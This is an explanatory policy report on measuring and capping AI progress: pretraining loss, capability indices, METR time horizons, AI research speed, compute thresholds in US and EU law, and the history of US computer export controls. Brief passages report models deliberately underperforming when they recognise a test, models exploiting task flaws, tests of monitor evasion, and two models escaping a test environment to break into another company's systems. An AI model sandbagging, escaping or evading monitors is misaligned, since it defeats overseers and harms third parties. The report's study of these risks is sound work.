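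Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss cap, using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its loss, corrected for tokenizers. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a loss cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The uncertainty is wide, with between 35% and 75% of the speed remaining. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into later training than the developers in his sample had reason to, so the cap could slow progress less than he estimated.

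Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that later training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the loss limit. They still consider a loss limit better than nothing if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would create a standard that others could improve. They would prefer a version that also limited research on pretraining methods, because unused improvements would otherwise accumulate.

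The main advantage of loss is that it provides an earlier warning than any of the other measures. Developers can measure it throughout pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit. Kaplan notes that they can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Benchmark composites

Unlike loss, the ECI reflects gains from every stage of training. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. A single benchmark stops being useful when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so Epoch AI links older, easier benchmarks to newer, harder ones through models tested on both. If several models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, and a model tested only on the second can still be scored on the common scale.

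The statistical method is item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. With a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1 (invented figures), a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 73%, and one at 170 would score 88%. The fitting procedure estimates all these values together from the published results.

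ECI scores have no natural zero or unit. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading models have been gaining 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the nearly seven-point confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro equals about five months of progress.

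A model's score also depends on the benchmarks used and on how much reasoning time and which tools testers give it, which is why GPT-5 is listed with a named setting. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic's version of the ECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The o3 score of 149 therefore cannot be compared with a limit set in Epoch AI's public index. A law would have to name the version of the index and the test settings, and state what happens when Epoch AI adds benchmarks. Epoch AI planned to keep its two reference scores roughly constant when it added them, but other models' scores could still shift.

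A high general score also doesn't show which dangers a model poses. A model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software but mediocre elsewhere could stay under a ceiling on the composite score. A regulator could set limits on narrower scores, such as those Epoch AI publishes for software engineering and mathematics, though each would be based on fewer tests.

A company that wants to stay under the ceiling could submit its model with a low limit on reasoning, or train it to fail some of the questions. Even without such training, the model might deliberately do badly if it recognised the test. Independent testers could try to draw out its full ability, but only after the developer had built it, which may be too late to prevent theft or misuse inside the company.

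### Task time horizons

METR's time horizons express capability in more familiar terms, as human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and fits a curve:

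probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model has an even chance on an 8-hour task, an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. The 8 hours are the person's working time, not the model's, which is usually much shorter. METR compares the model to somebody new to the project, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean that the model can replace an experienced employee.

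The tasks are directly relevant to some of the dangers, because a model that can do long machine learning projects is closer to improving its successors. METR also runs the same tasks on models from different companies, which makes the models fairly easy to compare. But there are too few long tasks to measure today's best models. The set has about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in March, so a ceiling set above the December frontier would probably be too high for the tasks to measure.

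Even within the measurable range, the analysis can change the result considerably. In March, METR (2026) examined its own assumptions and found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic replied that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. The confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it.

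A company near a limit could lower its model's measured horizon by making the model more reliable on short tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. METR also found that reasonable alternative curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%, so a regulator would have to specify the method as well as the limit.

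A company could easily game the measurement if it knew what the tasks were. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the tasks behind the graph were between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long, and that a public document described their topics. A company could buy training data on those topics to raise its score or, under a ceiling, train its model to fail such tasks. New secret tasks would help, but METR needs people to spend days attempting each long task to measure its difficulty.

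An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff check whether models passed by exploiting flaws in the tasks. That wait would be tolerable before a public release, but it is slow for a company that wants to start using a new model internally on the day training finishes. The company may be training an even stronger model by the time the results arrive.

### The speed of AI research

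If the main danger is recursive self-improvement, a regulator could measure how fast a company is improving its models and how much of that speed comes from AI. METR tried to measure both at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

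METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's internal ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this was either because Anthropic's earlier figures had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

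A limit would be hard to enforce on this evidence. Suppose the law barred companies from improving their models at more than twice the historical rate. METR's central estimate would put Anthropic just under the limit, but the confidence interval would extend well above it. The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes most of it to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

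Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed it, based on METR's findings and the policy. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. If the policy had been a ceiling, Anthropic and METR could have spent months arguing over whether the company had to stop.

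Other companies and the public could not have settled the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted, to avoid helping other AI developers, most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way.

Access to internal models also changed the finding. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. That argument no longer held once METR included unreleased Anthropic models. A regulator relying on public data might therefore miss an acceleration until the models behind it were released.

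Research speed is the most direct measure of the process that pacing is meant to slow, but it reflects a company's work over many months, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to stop a particular training run. A company could also influence the result through what it records, what it shows the assessors, and how its staff describe the help they get from AI. Research speed would be more useful for deciding when to tighten other limits.

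### Combining measures

| Measure | Dangerous capability | Comparison across companies | Available before training ends | How to look weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Misses gains from later training | Possible with a shared text and a correction for tokenizers | Yes | Raise loss on the test text |
| ECI | General capability, not specific dangers | Possible with the same benchmarks and settings | No | Use weak settings or train the model to fail |
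| Time horizon | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Possible, but unreliable above 16 hours | No | Fail a few long tasks |
| Research speed | Closest to recursive self-improvement | Difficult, because much of the evidence is secret | No | Withhold evidence or understate AI's role |

Anthropic's counter-proposal keeps loss as one measure among several. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model (such as the ECI), tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies and check the figures for models that outsiders cannot use. Kaplan thinks these measures could support Amodei's waiting period.

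Kaplan and Pachocki are closer than their exchange might suggest, since Pachocki also wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's list is more specific about what those other measurements could be. Its test of monitor evasion is especially relevant to a milestone rule, because a model's ability to evade today's monitors is evidence that developers have not reached the milestone. But neither man has published a formula for combining several results into one decision.

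Setting a separate limit on each measure would prevent a company from offsetting a dangerous gain on one by doing worse on another, as it could if a regulator averaged them. With a minimum loss of 0.89 and a maximum score of 145, for example, the loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and the score limit would have blocked o3. To evade both limits, a company would have to hide the model's capability on both measures. The drawback is that the errors from each limit accumulate. GPT-4.5 would have been illegal, while the more capable o1 would have been allowed.

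Using the measures in sequence would avoid this mistake. A loss of 0.89 could be the threshold at which the developer must notify the regulator and give auditors access, while the ceiling could apply to the tested capability of the finished model. Loss would then provide an early warning without being treated as a complete measure of capability. Developers could still build a model that exceeded the ceiling, so the rule would also have to require them to keep the model secure and out of use until the tests were complete.

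## How do compute thresholds in AI law age, and how are they updated?

The compute thresholds in today's AI laws trigger duties, such as publishing safety documents or reporting incidents, but don't ban models above the threshold as a ceiling would. Both kinds of limit become outdated as algorithmic efficiency rises. With an outdated trigger, a regulator misses some reports or receives needless ones, while an outdated ceiling would allow models it was meant to prevent or forbid models that had become harmless.

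### How a fixed limit loosens

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a newer method needs to match an older result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Estimates for recent general-purpose models show faster gains, of about threefold a year in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

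Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the ECI but different units. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

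Suppose a law sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP. After two years, developers can use that much compute to reach a capability that would have required 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, lawmakers would have to cut the limit to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

Legislators might want to allow some growth. If a is the yearly gain in efficiency and G is the yearly growth they will allow in effective compute, then

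limit after t years = starting limit × (G/a)^t

Growth of g units a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues corresponds to G = e^(g/k). With a sixfold efficiency gain, a limit that starts at 10^26 would move as follows:

| Capability growth allowed | G | Limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Half the past pace (0.275 units a year) | 5.1 | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The past pace (0.55 units a year) | 26 | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |

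To let capability grow at half its past pace, the law would have to lower the compute limit slightly every year. Each lower limit would need to apply only to new training runs, since a model trained last year does not become more capable when the limit falls.

Leaving the limit at 10^26 would allow about 0.3 units of growth a year, a little over half the past pace. Ho and colleagues also convert their scale into METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. By that conversion, time horizons would triple every year under the fixed limit, whereas they would grow more than sevenfold a year at the past pace.

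The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Across the three families, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. A limit of 10^26 would never need to change if there were no gain, but at fiftyfold a year it would have to fall to 4 × 10^22 within two years to hold capability constant. Ho and colleagues are most suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, although they found no strong reason to discard it.

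A schedule based on the wrong rate would drift quickly. If a law were based on sixfold gains a year but the true rate was threefold, the limit after two years would allow a quarter of the effective compute it allowed at the start. If the true rate was twelvefold, it would allow four times as much.

Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient but a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A rate measured on small models could therefore understate how fast a compute limit on large ones is loosening.

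A regulator could try to measure the rate of AI progress continually instead of assuming one in advance. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Officials could use such a measurement to decide when to review a limit, but false alarms would be too common for them to adjust the limit automatically.

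### Who may change the number

The 10^26 FLOP threshold entered American policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above that level to the government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to replace these provisional figures with technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order. If training efficiency has improved sixfold a year, 10^26 FLOP can now achieve what took about 2 × 10^28 FLOP three years ago, when Biden signed the order. If it has improved threefold a year, the equivalent is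 about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit provision for updating its threshold. It requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within a set period. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm than it would in a law that relied on compute alone. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

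California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given the state's Government Operations Agency similar power to reset the compute thresholds by regulation. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would also have covered some models that developers made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one at a cost of more than $10 million, and raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation.

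The inflation clause would have raised the cost threshold over time, but holding capability constant would have required lowering it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together with sixfold efficiency gains a year, that would cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold annually. Training that cost $10 million would cost about $160,000 two years later.

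In September 2025, Newsom signed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced that power with an annual report to the legislature.

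The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of industry, academics, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them
- whether the test is simple
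- whether outsiders can verify the result

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definition of a frontier model each year. The department must aim for a definition that developers can apply early, that is simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets these three aims better than most measures of capability. The department can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature must then pass a bill to adopt it. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. If training became six times as efficient each year, a given amount of compute would by then achieve what took about 56 times as much when he signed it.

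Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a guard against scope creep, because growing investment could push more and more models over the threshold. That would be a reason to raise the threshold, but rising efficiency is a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep covering models of the same capability. SB 53's instruction to keep the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development" doesn't settle which to do, because last year's frontier model may still be dangerous after the frontier moves.

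The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10^26 threshold. California's review does not bind either state, so if California lowered its threshold, developers could face different definitions of a frontier model until the other states followed.

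There is no federal threshold. In October 2026, the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Safety advocates also objected, partly because they said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the bill.

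Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models and that compliance costs would favour well-funded laboratories over smaller ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Adding a revenue test can reduce that problem. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so California could lower the compute threshold without imposing those duties on start-ups.

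### Most of 2026's Claude models are below the line

Four days after Sacks spoke, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He attributed the recent growth in capabilities mainly to algorithmic progress, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

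Companies usually keep training compute figures secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that disclosing them had a competitive downside but that the issue had become too important to stay quiet about, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. SB 53 also counts that compute, so these models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

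The law still covers Anthropic, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But some duties apply to individual models. The National Law Review explains that a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model that advances the state of the art with fewer than 10^26 operations would not trigger that duty.

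The largest Claude models may still be above 10^26. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26. If that is right, 10^25 would be 30 times less than the compute used by one of the largest Claude models, not 100 times less. For the many models under 10^26, the gap would be less than tenfold.

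In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on the 10^26 compute threshold. Anthropic supported that threshold as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

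At sixfold gains a year, lowering a compute threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. Since SB 53 is just over 14 months old, lowering its threshold to 10^25 operations now would restore roughly the level of capability it covered when Newsom signed it. The new threshold would become outdated in the same way, perhaps faster. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

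Anthropic can use a lot of compute even if its individual training runs are small. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that compute goes to experiments and to serving customers, which a threshold on individual training runs doesn't count. Like Kaplan, McCandlish wants regulators to look beyond the size of a run to capability and research speed.

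### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A relative threshold is an indexed rule that covers every model within a set distance of the largest training run so far. For example, it might cover all models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models fixed and relative thresholds would catch:

| Threshold | Models caught (median forecast) |
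|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 in total by the end of 2028 |
| At least about a third of the largest run | 7 a year |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 15 a year |
| At least about a thirtieth of the largest run | 21–22 a year |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year, while the number above a relative threshold stays roughly constant, which would help a regulator with a fixed number of staff. The forecast divides the expected supply of AI compute among models of different sizes, following trends from 2017 to 2023, and its ranges for the number of models above a relative threshold are wide. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the forecast number of models above 10^26 could be too high, especially if other developers have also begun to get more from smaller training runs.

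A relative threshold keeps the workload steady by releasing older levels of capability from oversight. The figures from Ho and colleagues imply that frontier training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year. At that pace, a training run the size of today's largest would fall below a tenth of the new maximum after about 19 months. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model trained at that size would then have 16 times the effective compute of today's largest model, yet its developer would have no duties. This makes sense if the law is meant to cover the newest models, but much less if some capabilities are dangerous no matter how many companies have them.

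The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. One company could raise the threshold for everyone by training one very large model, and smaller competitors would then escape their duties.

The same rule would hardly restrain a determined developer if it were used as a ceiling. Suppose a law allowed each run to use at most twice the compute of the largest run so far. If every run went to the limit, the tenth would use 1,024 times as much compute as the largest run before the law. The law would also need a minimum interval between increases, which would make it partly a calendar rule.

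### Compute as a first filter

The expectation that compute rules would become outdated predates most of the laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that progress in hardware and software would erode many of these rules by making each level of capability cheaper. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler still defended thresholds. They considered compute the best available tool for identifying potentially risky models, which regulators would then examine more closely. They thought it should be supplemented with capability tests because it was not sufficient by itself, and they considered effective compute a highly promising measure.

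The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which quotes her, also describes several ways to gain capability without a large training run. A model can spend more compute reasoning about each answer. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the model's pretraining compute.

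Reasoning models soon made Hooker's objection more pressing. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below a training threshold could match models above it if its user used enough compute to run it, though a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much compute per answer might not be able to use most of it. A threshold could also count the compute used to run a model, but then the developer could no longer know before training whether the law would apply, because that would depend partly on how people used the model.

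Effective compute, the refinement Heim and Koessler prefer, would correct for better training methods if regulators could measure the improvement. Regulators would need to know each company's efficiency, because an industry average would understate the capability of a model from an unusually efficient developer. Companies guard that information even more closely than the size of their training runs, since it shows how good their methods are.

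Events since 2024 support Hooker's view that a fixed threshold is weak, but they do not refute the case for using one as a first filter. Heim and Koessler never claimed that every model below the threshold was safe. The threshold has to be low enough to catch the dangerous models, and at 10^26 operations it now misses some that advance the frontier. Lowering it to 10^25 would catch more of them, but regulators would also have to use other tests to clear many harmless models.

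California may come to rely less on the filter. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes a proposed power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Such a cap would be a ceiling rather than a trigger, but the announcement does not specify a level or a rule for raising it.

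## How did export controls on computers and chips keep moving their limits?

Since the early 1990s, the United States has limited exports of powerful computers by their measured performance, and has repeatedly raised the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Between 1993 and 2002, the limit for countries such as China and Russia rose almost a thousandfold. These controls are probably the longest record of a government repeatedly raising a technical limit.

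Presidents decided each increase separately instead of following a rule set in advance, so these limits were not strictly rising ceilings. For China and Russia, they were also closer to trigger thresholds, because a company could still export a faster computer with a licence from the Commerce Department. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the department approved 15 of the 16 applications it received in 2001 for computers at or above that year's limit. The rules amounted to a ban only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

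### Measuring a computer

From 1991 to 2006, the government rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating of a single processor was

performance = R × (1/3 + w/96)

where R is the processor's peak speed in millions of operations per second and w is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. An exporter used whichever type of operation gave the highest result, then added up the processors, with a discount for those after the first.

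The CTP formula began to fail when makers of cheap processors added circuits for sound and video, which perform many operations on short numbers at once. Suppose a processor can do 1 billion 64-bit operations a second or 4 billion 16-bit ones (invented figures). It rates 1,000 MTOPS on the 64-bit operations and 2,000 on the 16-bit ones, although the extra speed is useless for simulating a nuclear explosion, which needs long, precise numbers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, acknowledged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that CTP overstated the scientific power of such systems by up to a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and mattered more for national security.

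Its replacement was adjusted peak performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT):

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, which roughly accounts for how much of its peak speed each type achieves in practice. An exporter could usually calculate the result from a product brochure.

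The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates the APP of several machines. A processor that runs at 2.6 GHz and completes two operations per cycle has a speed of 0.0052 teraflops and an APP of 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors has an APP of about 1.6 WT, more than twice the 2006 limit of 0.75. But the guide rates a cluster of four-processor servers connected by ordinary Ethernet at only 0.00624 WT, however many servers it has, because only one server counts. Chinese clusters built from such parts already ranked among the world's fastest computers, and the bureau took this into account when it set the limit.

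| Date | Limit for countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 MTOPS |
| September 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
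| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |

The dates are those of announcements, except in 1996 and 2006, and some increases took effect later. From 1993 to 2002, the limit doubled about every ten months on average. Most of the increases came in the last few years of that period, and the limit rose almost sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002. It kept rising under the new formula and reached 70 WT by the mid-2020s.

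Officials sometimes forgot to update related limits. Until 2006, one provision on how the government processed licence applications still used a cut-off of 500 MTOPS because the bureau had repeatedly overlooked it when raising the main limit. A separate anti-terrorism control stood at 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s.

### A floor and an upper bound

In 1993, President Clinton decided to review the computer limits periodically. The first major study, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (Stanford University, 1995), compared the performance level below which the government could no longer control exports with the levels that important government applications required.

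The limit has a floor, because refusing to sell buyers in China an American computer achieves little if they can get one from another country or assemble one from parts sold in shops. Export officials call supply from other countries "foreign availability". GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes a floor of 7,000 MTOPS from the Stanford study, below which controls would be ineffective. The 1996 limit for civilian buyers was also 7,000 MTOPS.

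The applications set an upper bound on the limit. If designing a certain weapon takes a computer of 20,000 MTOPS, a limit meant to hinder that design must be lower. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), examined whether any limit could still satisfy both conditions. This required that some important applications depend on high-performance computers, that countries of concern be able to pursue those applications, and that the computers have features that made them controllable.

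The floor rises as computers improve, while the upper bound for a particular application stays roughly the same. If the floor started at 7,000 MTOPS and doubled every 18 months, it would pass the 20,000 MTOPS needed for the invented weapon in a little over two years. After that, no limit could keep the necessary computers from a determined buyer. The government could still protect more demanding applications, but it would have to decide which ones to give up on.

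In practice, officials mostly based the limits on which computers they could still control. Defense Department officials told GAO that the market and the government's ability to control exports had determined the 190,000 MTOPS limit, not the computers' military uses. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the department's own military computing needs. In 2001, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more, one-nineteenth of the new limit, would significantly help Chinese weapons designers.

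Officials could have tied the limit to the market openly, with an indexed rule. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing performance levels instead. Such a rule would have been more predictable than presidential decisions, but it would still have raised the limit as the market advanced, without any check on what the newly permitted computers could do.

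### How presidents justified the increases

GAO examined the increases from 1996 onwards and repeatedly found the reasons for them inadequate. In 1998, it found that the Stanford study lacked evidence that high-performance computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them. A year later, it found that the president had implied more foreign supply than the evidence supported, since American companies and their partners overwhelmingly dominated the market. The president justified the 1999 increase by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO pointed out in 2000 that neither term was clearly defined in law or regulation.

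The evidence for raising a limit could be weak, as it was in 2002. The government expected ten companies to sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten in the spring and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The forecast had come from the computer industry, whose lobbying had prompted the review. Commerce officials could have checked it with a formal study of foreign availability, but they told GAO they lacked the resources.

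The State Department replied that the main conclusion was still correct because countries could link smaller computers to get the same computing power. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that such clusters were not comparable to a single high-performance machine. The Chinese clusters of 2006 later supported the State Department's position on availability. But GAO had criticised the government for raising the limit before the computers were available and without assessing the military consequences, so their later availability does not undermine that criticism.

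Congress had already tried to slow the increases. The 1996 rules left exporters to determine whether a buyer was military, and in 1997 several companies exported computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. In the defence authorization act for 1998, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling to countries of concern. Before raising the notification threshold, the president had to report on whether comparable computers were available from other countries, on all significant military uses of the newly permitted computers, and on how those uses would affect national security. The increase could take effect only after a waiting period, originally 180 days and later 60.

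Neither the report nor the wait did much to restrain the limit, which rose faster after 1998 than before. Congress had required the president to justify an increase but not to get its approval, so a poor report did not stop one. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president had again not fully addressed the act's requirements. The wait also meant that a new limit could be outdated by the time it took effect. At the average pace of the 1990s, the limit needed to rise by about half during a 180-day wait and by about 15% during a 60-day one. Officials could compensate by setting limits for computers they expected to exist later, but that made them more dependent on industry forecasts.

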